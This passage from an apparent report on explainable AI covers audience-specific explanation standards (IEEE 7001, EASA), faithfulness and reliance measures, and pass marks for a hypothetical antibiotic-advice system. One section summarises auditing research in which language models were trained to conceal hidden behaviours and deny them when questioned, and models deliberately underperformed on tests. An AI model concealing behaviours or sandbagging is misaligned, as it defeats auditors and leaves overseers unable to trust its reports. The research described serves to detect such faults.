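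Both groups mostly preferred ordinary language. But the AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions, while the other group had no clear preference on intelligence. *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides by Lahaye (2024), includes comments that help to explain why. A student wrote that the robot with the numbers "was using some mathematical calculations to determine which way to move". The student admitted not understanding the method, which the robot that announced its actions had also used. A participant without an AI background reasoned, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

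Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. The students expected to be able to use them, while the others were impressed because they couldn't. The students were undergraduates rather than working developers, and ranking imaginary robots is very different from approving a medical system. But the experiment suggests that technical reviewers in particular may trust a table of figures before finding out what it measures, because it looks like the kind of evidence they have learned to respect.

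### Audits with planted flaws

A technical specialist's main task is to discover whether a model has a fault that its developer hasn't mentioned or doesn't know about. How well anyone does this is hard to measure on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of their faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told what it is can find it.

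Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They produced 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses after each investigation. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

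| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a method that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that writes many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

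Extra tools made the auditor perform worse in two of these rows. Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some models, but the most successful tools used only the models' written output.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour when tested separately, yet the auditor did no better with them. The auditor sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes couldn't tell useful output from noise, and sometimes had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. The clinicians who saw the highlighted bones may also have had the information they needed but failed to reach a correct judgement from it.

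A stronger AI auditor would presumably find more, and a skilled human team might too, though human teams can also do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which a small team had to identify which of five models were performing below their real ability on tests. The team classified one of the five correctly, and two after receiving more time and more powerful methods. Only two of the models were underperforming, so declaring all five sound would have got three right.

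These results don't provide a detection rate for real audits. The study by Taylor and colleagues had one team and a handful of models, and the team's colleagues had set out to make the task difficult. A flaw that arises by accident might be easier or harder to find. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the best tool reached about 87% on the easiest group of models.

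A standard for technical specialists should require that the auditor and their tools be tested together on models with known flaws before the audit. It isn't enough for a developer to give the auditor access to the model and a set of respected tools. The test should also include some models without flaws, to count false alarms. In the exercise at the UK institute, the team wrongly suspected all three sound models in its first attempt.

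Taylor and colleagues also required evidence that others could follow. To win, the team had to support each accusation with an argument that a referee rated sufficiently clear. A hospital deciding whether to buy the antibiotic system needs evidence it can follow from its auditor, since it can't repeat the audit. An auditor who finds nothing should say which flaws she looked for and how often her methods have caught such flaws before, or the hospital may mistake a weak search for a clean result.

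How hard this is depends on the model. The original antibiotic system is a logistic regression with ten inputs, so a technical specialist can read every coefficient and confirm in an afternoon that the clinic is running that model. If the patient's app uses a chatbot instead, no one can read the model that way, and the auditor's record of finding planted flaws may be the best available evidence of what her search was likely to miss.

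## Standards that already set different requirements for different audiences

A hospital that bought the antibiotic system could write down what the patient, the telephone adviser, the physician and the auditor should each be able to find out. IEEE and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have already written requirements of this kind. IEEE's requirements cover autonomous systems in general, including care robots, chatbots and medical diagnosis programs, while EASA's cover machine learning in aviation.

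### Five groups and five scales

IEEE standard 7001-2021 is meant to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2022). It has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

Transparency isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption, so each scale consists of yes-or-no tests. As Winfield and colleagues explain, each level names something that a system must provide for the group, and an assessor checks whether it is there. These are the scales for two of the groups:

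| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the system has just done | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
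| 4 | A brief explanation of what the system does in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log as well |

The wording for users follows *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a draft from August 2021 and reports no significant changes in the published standard. The levels for investigators are those Winfield and colleagues gave for robots when the standard was still a draft. Their version of the users' scale required a manual at level 1 and left level 5 undefined.

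The standard also divides users into non-experts, domain experts and superusers. In computing, a superuser has more control over a system than ordinary users, as the person who configures it does. Non-experts include people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system and people who use it every day. The patient and the telephone adviser would therefore both be non-experts, while the physician would be a domain expert. The same users' scale would apply to all three, so a hospital could set different requirements for them only by requiring different levels on that scale.

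A system's level for one group does not indicate its level for another, so an overall score would hide a fault that affects only one group. For example, a robot could answer all of a nurse's questions aloud but keep no record for an investigator to examine. Another robot could log all its decisions and reasons but come without even a manual for the nurse.

Within a group, the levels usually build on each other. An investigator, for example, needs to know what the robot did before a log of its reasons is much use. The users' levels in the draft were an exception, because a designer could offer an interactive guide instead of a manual.

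Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot that comes with only a manual would qualify, so Winfield and colleagues warn that merely stating that a system complies would be misleading. The supplier should report a level for each group. The appropriate levels depend on how much harm the system could do, which its designers estimate in a separate ethical risk assessment.

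### A cleaning robot for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the process with a fictional company, nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, and then sets these requirements:

| Group | Level | What the company will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
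| General public | 1 and 2 | A robot that is obviously a machine, lights and sounds that show what it is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
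| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, a process of ethical governance, and records of all three |

The lawyers' 4 is mostly paperwork the company already has, whereas a 4 for users would mean a robot that answers hypothetical questions. The numbers can't be compared between groups, so the lawyers' 4 doesn't mean that they have to understand the robot better than the nurses do.

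The company rejects levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, which the lights and sounds will indicate. This is reasonable for most of what a vacuum cleaner does. But a light can show a nurse that the robot has stopped without showing why, and if it is blocking the door of a ward, she will want to know whether it is going to move.

For investigators, the company stops at level 3, so the log will contain the robot's decisions but not the reasons for them. The company's reasons are again the small number of behaviours and, more convincingly, that the robot doesn't learn. If the robot runs over a patient's foot, an investigator may be able to feed the logged sensor readings into an identical robot and see whether it makes the same decision. A robot that had kept learning since the accident might make a different decision.

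### A feature that may explain nothing

An assessor can award level 3 after confirming only that a "why?" button produces an explanation, without checking whether a nurse would understand it.

Even that can be hard to judge. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems, and showed each of them one of the first three user levels with an example about moderating online videos or scoring credit applications. Four thought the level was appropriate for the example, 11 thought so only under certain conditions and seven didn't. A software engineer with 30 years' experience said he couldn't tell whether he had met level 1, because it didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know. Unfamiliarity with standards may partly explain these responses, since 18 of the 22 didn't use them when designing the parts of a system that users see.

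The levels also don't test whether an explanation is true. The standard defines transparency as truthful information, but a system can have a working "why?" function that invents reasons, in violation of that definition. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) makes this criticism of the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. The example specifies levels 1 to 4 for clinicians, which let them ask the system "why?" and "what if?". But nobody has to show how the system derives its answers, whether they match its actual reasons or how confident it is.

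This gap matters more now than when the working group wrote the draft. In 2021, most robots could not reach levels 3 and 4. A language model can now answer "why?" and "what if?" questions about almost anything. When Winikoff and colleagues assessed ChatGPT as an adviser on what to do in a city, it provided different kinds of explanation better than they expected, but they found no information about whether anyone had taken steps to make the explanations reflect the real reasons. Developers can now add the feature easily but still struggle to show that its answers are true.

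The choice of level can also be questionable. According to Schor and colleagues, the standard's credit-scoring example doesn't recommend level 4 for users, who in this case are loan applicants. An applicant therefore needn't get the "what if?" function that the clinicians get, although what would happen if she owed $4,000 less may be the most useful thing she could learn.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

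EASA (2024) published Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024 as guidance rather than law. Its numbered objectives describe what the agency is likely to expect from an *applicant*, a company seeking approval for a machine-learning system.

EASA separates two kinds of explainability by audience. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to examine the system in depth. *Operational explainability* is for the people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

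For the first kind, the applicant should list everyone who needs explanations, along with their responsibilities and expected expertise. The explanations should help them connect inputs with outputs, find any remaining bias and check that the system has no unintended behaviour. An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. EASA expects explanations of the whole model to be mainly for technical staff, and says explanations of single outputs can be simple enough for pilots too.

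The applicant should also record data for three purposes. The airline needs records to monitor whether its crews are using the system safely, the manufacturer needs them to see whether the system still works as expected, and investigators need them after an accident. On an aircraft, the investigators' copy has to survive a crash. It should let them reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and the crew broke down. This may require recordings of what the crew said or did at their workstations, which the cleaning robot's log would not include.

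Some objectives serve both audiences. The system should indicate how confident it is and monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. If they aren't, it should warn the user in time to act, and the user should have learned in training how to respond.

### What a pilot should receive

EASA acknowledges that nobody can assess explainability until somebody has broken it down into more practical qualities. For operational explainability it proposes five, which it calls attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The applicant starts with objective EXP-10, which is to work out what explanation each output needs. The next seven objectives cover the attributes:

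| Attribute | Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | EXP-11 | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form |
| Relevance | EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13 | Choose the amount of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
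| | EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised |
| Timeliness | EXP-15 | Decide when explanations will be available |
| | EXP-16 | Let users request an explanation or more detail |
| Validity | EXP-17 | Make sure that each explanation is valid |

If an AI assistant recommends diverting a flight to another airport, a relevant explanation might include the goal (to land before a storm arrives), the facts it used, how it weighed safety against cost, and the source of its weather data. EASA emphasises the data source because two pilots may get their weather information from different sources, and they need to know that they are working from the same one.

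The amount of detail in an explanation depends on how busy the pilots are. Pilots with an hour to spare could compare the assistant's reasons for each airport. In an emergency, they might see only "Divert: storm at destination" because a long explanation would take too much effort to absorb.

The right time for an explanation also varies. If the system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies and could startle them. EASA sees no benefit in an explanation during a time-critical situation, so the crew would get it afterwards. This fits the preferences of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed, and EXP-16 would give them the "Why?" button that several had suggested.

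Validity is closest to what this report calls explanation accuracy, and it is the least developed of the five attributes. EASA suggests how an applicant could meet the objective for each of the other four, but for validity it states only the objective and does not define the term. Applicants therefore have guidance on the wording and timing of an explanation, but little on how to check that it is true.

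### How the need changes with the AI's authority

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have, and expects users to need different explanations at each level:

| Level | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | A display that makes nearby aircraft easier to see | Nothing beyond what existing design rules require |
| 1B: assistance | An assistant that recommends where to divert | Enough to help the user decide |
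| 2A: cooperation | A system that configures the aircraft for landing under an agreed division of tasks | Enough to work alongside it |
| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot that shares ideas and can change the division of tasks | Enough to discuss and negotiate with it |
| 3A: more autonomous | A system that flies several drones while one person on the ground can intervene | Enough to override it when necessary |
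| 3B: fully autonomous | A flight with no human user | Nothing, because there is no user |

A pilot's need for explanations increases as the system takes over more of the work, then disappears when there is no longer a pilot. Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level of automation, and their requirements depend mainly on how serious a failure would be. When a flight has no crew, an investigator may need the recorded data even more, because nobody on board can describe what happened.

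The first row is open to question. A pilot using an improved traffic display makes every decision herself, but she may still rely on it to show all the aircraft. She needs to know when it is likely to miss some, though not how it detected each one. EASA answers that existing rules on cockpit design already cover such displays.

### Experience, trust and training

EASA suggests that an experienced user may need less detail than a novice, although people often assume that experts want more. A novice might need advice or a fuller explanation to follow what the system proposes. The engineer who certifies the diversion assistant would then get the most detail, a new pilot less, and an experienced pilot the least.

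The research on gist that Broniatowski reviewed is consistent with EASA's claim. But EASA gives no experimental evidence for it, and experience can mean experience of flying or of a particular system. A pilot with 10,000 flying hours is still a novice with the diversion assistant on the day her airline installs it. She will understand the weather at a glance but won't yet know when the assistant tends to be wrong. An applicant should therefore ask how much experience users have with the system as well as with flying.

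A more serious problem is that EXP-13 also tells applicants to consider how much users trust the system. EASA reasons that people who trust it may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may ask for more. That is probably true, but trust is a poor basis for deciding how much to tell them. A pilot who trusts the system too much would receive the least information to help them notice a mistake. It would be safer to base the amount of detail on how reliable the system has been in similar conditions.

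EASA also counts training as a form of explanation. It uses the term *latent explainability* for what users learn in advance about how a system works. This knowledge lets them work out for themselves why the system acted as it did. For example, pilots who have learned that the diversion assistant always prefers airports with long runways won't need a message about runways during a storm.

Latent explainability saves time when it is scarce, but the pilot's explanation is her own guess. It may be wrong, particularly if an update has changed the system since she was trained. Her training also can't cover a fault on the current flight, such as a weather feed that stopped an hour ago. Latent explainability is therefore a good substitute for repeating general facts about the system, but not for information about the current case.

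### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has since started to turn its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) listed its recent work in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, but did not mention a second proposal.

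The 2025 proposal sets some limits that the agency expects to relax later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's role can be and wouldn't let certified systems keep learning in service. Developers would have to make changes through a controlled, documented process. This would help protect latent explainability, because what a pilot learned about the system would stay true at least until the next update, and her airline would know when to retrain her.

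The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's approach is less strict. Issue 2 says that its process for developing neural networks may not make their inner design transparent enough, and it also relies on explanation methods, monitoring and recorded data.

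In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The user of a Level 3 system may be far away or absent. Someone supervising several drones from the ground can't look out of a cockpit window to check the system's output, so she may depend on its explanations more than a pilot would.

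EASA now also describes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting with a user or affecting decisions. The agency's basic principle is still that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

### ISO/IEC's list of roles

ISO/IEC's technical specification defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. On this definition, a system can only be called explainable to a particular audience.

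The specification lists more roles than IEEE or EASA, including developers, users, auditors, regulators, data providers and people affected by a system's decisions. One person can have several objectives. A judge may want to know whether to use a program that predicts the risk of releasing defendants on bail, and later whether its score for one defendant is reliable. A doctor may want to know whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis, or how to tell a patient about a serious illness.

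ISO/IEC also recommend explaining different causes to different people. A developer can change the system, so an explanation for her should refer to the system's characteristics. A loan applicant can change only her own circumstances, so if several inputs influenced the decision, the explanation can concentrate on those she controls.

That is sensible, but the specification adds that such an explanation can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A lender might use this to justify giving a reason that had no influence on the decision. The specification would be safer if it let lenders choose which true causes to give but prohibited false ones.

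### Who decides what counts as a pass

The schemes divide people differently, and neither IEEE nor EASA has a separate place for each person in the antibiotic example:

| Person | IEEE 7001 | EASA Concept Paper, if applied to medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with the app | User (non-expert) | No clear place, since the operational audience consists of people at work |
| Telephone adviser | User (non-expert) | Operational |
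| Physician | User (domain expert) | Operational, with the detail adjusted to her expertise |
| Auditor or investigator | Certifier or investigator | Development and post-operations |

IEEE covers a wider range of people than EASA, including bystanders and lawyers. EASA doesn't name passengers as an audience, presumably because they can't act on an explanation of the autopilot. Patients can act on an explanation of medical advice, so a health regulator that copied EASA's scheme would have to add them. But EASA's attributes describe what makes an explanation useful during work, which IEEE's levels barely cover. A hospital could use IEEE's groups to check that it hadn't forgotten anyone, and EASA's attributes to decide what explanations to give the adviser and the physician.

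It would still need a way to tell whether the explanations worked. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) argues that a requirement for an explanation has to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and in how much detail, and how to verify that the system meets the requirement. Verification is the weakest part of both schemes.

IEEE's levels have a definite test, though a useless explanation could pass it. EASA's objectives are closer to what matters, because an explanation that pilots misunderstand would not meet EXP-11. But EASA doesn't say how many pilots have to understand the explanation. If two companies each tested a diversion assistant on 20 pilots, and 19 interpreted the explanation correctly in one test but only 13 in the other, both companies could argue that their explanations are clear and unambiguous, as the objective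 requires.

There are good reasons not to set a single target for all of aviation. A misunderstood collision warning can kill people within seconds, while a maintenance engineer who misreads a corrosion forecast may have weeks to notice the mistake. The agency also reviews each application and can reject a low target. But applicants propose their own targets and have an interest in choosing ones their products already meet. Requiring them to commit to a target before testing any pilots could make their choices more honest.

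The 2025 proposal doesn't seem to remove this difficulty. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, so they would choose what to measure. A company could measure how often its assistant recommends the right airport but not whether pilots understand why, unless the agency asks for both.

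## Measuring explanations and setting a separate pass mark for each group

The company and the aviation agency have to agree on what to measure, whom to test and what result counts as a pass before anyone can say whether 13 correct pilots out of 20 is good enough. Choosing the measure is hard because a bad explanation can score well on any of the usual ones.

### Changing a cited factor

A faithfulness test checks whether the reasons in an explanation affected the output. The tester changes a factor that the explanation cites, runs the system again and compares the results. In the logistic regression, the reason "you have a cough" would pass, because deleting the cough raises the patient's probability of a bacterial illness from 9% to 21%. If the probability had stayed at 9%, the tester would have grounds to suspect that the reason was invented.

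*Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 research meeting in Germany (Dagstuhl Seminar 25142), describes two related qualities of explanations. A comprehensive explanation includes everything important that influenced the output, so removing all the factors it cites should change the output. A sufficient explanation cites the smallest set of factors that would produce the same output, so keeping only those factors should leave the output unchanged.

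Changing factors one at a time can make a true reason look false. For example, a network might advise against antibiotics whenever a patient has a cough or a runny nose. If a patient has both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the advice. The tester has to delete both together to see that they matter.

A good faithfulness score also doesn't show that the model is sound or that anyone understands the explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanations, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They warn against replacing such measures with a quick look at a few examples. When an explanation looks strange, people can't tell whether the model is flawed or the explanation misrepresents a good model.

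### Predicting, understanding and deciding

Simulatability is how well people can predict what a system will do. The tester shows participants new cases, with or without explanations, and asks what the system will recommend. The test is quick and each question has a right answer, but someone who can predict a system may still miss its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing a simple model's coefficients helped participants predict its output but made them less able to correct its worst error. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such simplified tasks did not reliably predict success at real ones.

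Comprehension questions test whether people have understood an explanation. Stumpf and colleagues recommend also asking people how well they think they understood, because someone who is wrongly confident may use the system too much. Neither kind of question tests whether the explanation is true or whether people will act on it. For example, a patient can correctly repeat that she should see a doctor after ten days and still not go.

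A test of task performance compares the decisions of people who see a system's advice and an explanation with those of people who see only the advice. Without the second group, the tester might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the advice. This kind of test comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants to know, but a single accuracy figure combines accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer who looked only at the overall figure might think that staff had become better at catching errors.

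### Appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the system's. But people may agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Testers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards.

Schemmer and colleagues used this method in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculated two ratios from the rest:

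- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that were followed by right advice
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that were followed by wrong advice

Here are invented results for a group of junior doctors who make 200 yes-or-no decisions about antibiotics:

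| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **158** |

RAIR is 30/40, or 75%, and RSR is 8/20, or 40%. The doctors accept most of the good advice they need, but they abandon more than half of the right answers that the system disagrees with.

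Other measures don't show this. The final answers agree with the advice in 182 cases (91%), but the doctors had agreed with it from the start in 140 of these. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, also uses a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which people move to the system's answer. In this example it is 42 of 60, or 70%, and it counts the 30 helpful changes and the 12 harmful ones alike.

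An older method measures how often people reject wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. The doctors do so in 8 of 40 cases, or 20%. This is lower than their RSR because it includes the 20 cases they had initially got wrong. RSR better shows how the system affects doctors' judgement, but the older figure is more useful for estimating how many patients receive bad treatment.

Results from different studies can therefore be hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older approach, ten used the two ratios, and two used a third approach based on whether the technology's influence helps or harms.

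Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people and the system together do better than either would alone. In the example, the doctors' first answers are right 70% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and the final answers are right 79% of the time. The doctors improved by nine points but still do not meet this standard, because always accepting the system's answer would have scored one point higher.

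These ratios require a first answer, which limits where testers can use them. The telephone adviser can't judge a throat infection, so her first answer would be a guess. Writing down an answer can also change how people respond to advice, as it did in the apartment-price experiments, so the test may overrate a system that normally shows its advice straight away.

### Satisfaction

Questionnaires about satisfaction and trust are easy to run, but what people say about a system is only loosely related to how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

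Sokol and Vogt (2024) warn in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that an explanation can convince people they understand a system when they don't. A hospital might still measure satisfaction to learn whether staff will tolerate a new screen, but it shouldn't let a high rating offset a low score on another measure.

### What researchers usually test

*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines how researchers evaluate explanations. It reviews papers on recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or products. The researchers used five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys and tests in operation.

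CSET found that researchers strongly favoured correctness tests over effectiveness tests. A correctness test checks whether a system matches its designers' specifications, while an effectiveness test checks whether it works as intended in the real world. For the antibiotic system, a correctness test might confirm that every explanation lists the three symptoms that counted most. An effectiveness test would check whether the list helps a physician notice that a symptom is missing. CSET acknowledges that researchers in other areas may test differently.

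A larger review suggests that the neglect of users is widespread. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the whole collection, had tested an explanation on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

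The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" or "evaluation", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as having no human test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, in which about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested explanations on users. One in five is probably a better estimate for prominent research, but it is still low for a field meant to help people understand things.

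The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In many, participants did little more than say whether an explanation seemed explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one.

### Matching the measure to the use

No hospital could test everything equally well, so it has to decide which qualities matter for each use. Liao and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing to rate the importance of 12 qualities from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings from both groups combined:

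| Quality of the explanation | Deciding with a system's help | Learning what a system can do | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Shows how certain the system is | 4.31 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |

Participants thought an auditor could cope with a difficult explanation as long as it was complete. They thought completeness mattered much less to someone making a decision than knowing how certain the system was. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation conveys certainty. They suggested asking people which outputs are doubtful and comparing their answers with the system's actual uncertainty.

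The specialists' ratings differed by use, but not detectably between systems that assessed loans, diagnosed patients or did other work. This supports setting requirements by task rather than by industry, but with only seven specialists per application, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The specialists rated personalisation 3.14 overall, and the crowd workers rated it 3.88. A hospital that let specialists choose the criteria for patients might therefore leave out something patients care about. But the survey recorded opinions, and people don't always know which explanations will help them.

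Stumpf and colleagues also match measures to uses. For an audit, they measure whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful, cover enough cases and stay similar for similar cases. They consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. They also measure the auditor's trust in the system, but this choice is hard to justify, since an auditor may feel confident because she has missed a fault.

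For a system that supports decisions, they propose a test in which nurses choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive care bed. Each nurse chooses alone, then sees the system's ranking and chooses again. One group sees only the ranking, while two other groups also see an explanation, of a different kind for each group. The system is right in 80% of cases, and they would report results separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital could adapt much of this test for the antibiotic system.

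### From a limit on harm to a pass mark

The hospital can derive each pass mark from the harm a mistake would do. The limits and thresholds from here on are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to choose its own with doctors and patients.

Suppose the app advises 10,000 people not to take antibiotics, and 9% of them have a bacterial illness after all. If two-thirds of those 900 are still ill after ten days, 600 people need to see a doctor. The hospital decides that at most 120 of them may stay at home because they misunderstood the app. No more than 20% of patients may then misunderstand when to seek help, so the pass mark is 80%:

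pass mark = 1 − (mistakes the hospital will accept ÷ people whom a mistake would harm)

The pass mark depends on how accurate the system is. If only 4.5% of these people had a bacterial illness, 300 would need to go back and the mark would fall to 60%. If 20% did, the mark would rise to 91%. The calculation assumes that everyone who understands the advice follows it, so a cautious hospital would set the mark higher.

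A score from a sample is only an estimate. If 170 of 200 patients answer correctly, the score is 85%, but another 200 patients might do worse. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true percentage in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The hospital uses a version called the Wilson interval, which works well for percentages, and requires its lower end to reach the pass mark. For a mark *m* and *n* participants, the share of correct answers must then be at least:

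m + 1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

With a mark of 80% and 200 patients, this comes to 85.5%. A result of 170 correct answers fails, because the lower end of the interval is 79.4%. A result of 172 passes, with a lower end of 80.5%. Smaller tests need higher scores:

| Participants | Correct answers needed for an 80% mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 37 | 92.5% |
| 100 | 88 | 88% |
| 200 | 172 | 86% |
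| 1,000 | 825 | 82.5% |

This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. An explanation that 85% of all patients would understand is good enough, but it would fail a test on 200 people more than half the time.

### Two tests for every version

Suppose the hospital is considering the version with a neural network and a separate program that writes the reasons. The patient, the telephone adviser and the physician would see different screens, but all of them would be based on the same network and reasons. The tester therefore starts with two tests that apply to all three.

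The first is a performance test, which checks the assumption behind the patients' pass mark that no more than 9% of people whom the system advises against antibiotics have a bacterial illness. The tester takes 1,000 such cases with laboratory results. This time the upper end of the interval must not exceed 9%, which allows at most 72 bacterial illnesses. She repeats the test for children, and sets a separate limit for unnecessary antibiotics because they do a different kind of harm.

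She should also question the 50% cut-off, because it treats a missed infection and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as equally bad. If the hospital thinks a missed infection is four times as bad, the system should recommend antibiotics when the probability of infection is above 20%, the point where the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal. It would then recommend antibiotics for the patient whose swollen lymph nodes raised her probability to 23%.

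The second is a faithfulness test. Suppose one patient in ten will apply the app's reasons to a later illness, such as by assuming that a runny nose always means a virus. If the hospital will accept false reasons misleading at most 50 of 10,000 patients in this way, no more than 5% of explanations may be false, so the pass mark is 95%. To meet it, 964 of 1,000 explanations have to pass when the tester changes the factors they cite.

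In the earlier example, the network's explanations were faithful in only 760 of 1,000 cases, so they would fail badly. For patients and advisers, the developers could drop the reasons and show only the advice, its limits and what to do next. The physician needs true reasons, so the developers would have to delay her version until they had a better explanation program, or go back to the logistic regression.

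Stumpf and colleagues also put technical checks before tests on people. Sokol and Vogt recommend using mainly algorithmic tests for the method that generates an explanation, and user tests for its presentation. Doing the technical checks first saves money and prevents a hospital from refining the wording of an explanation that is untrue. The remaining tests assume that the developers have fixed the program and passed the technical checks.

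### Patients

Two hundred patients each read the app's advice about an invented case and answer three questions in their own words:

| Question | Whom a mistake would harm, per 10,000 patients | Mistakes accepted | Pass mark | Correct answers needed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the app advise? | 1,000 who have old antibiotics at home and might take them | 300 | 70% | 153 |
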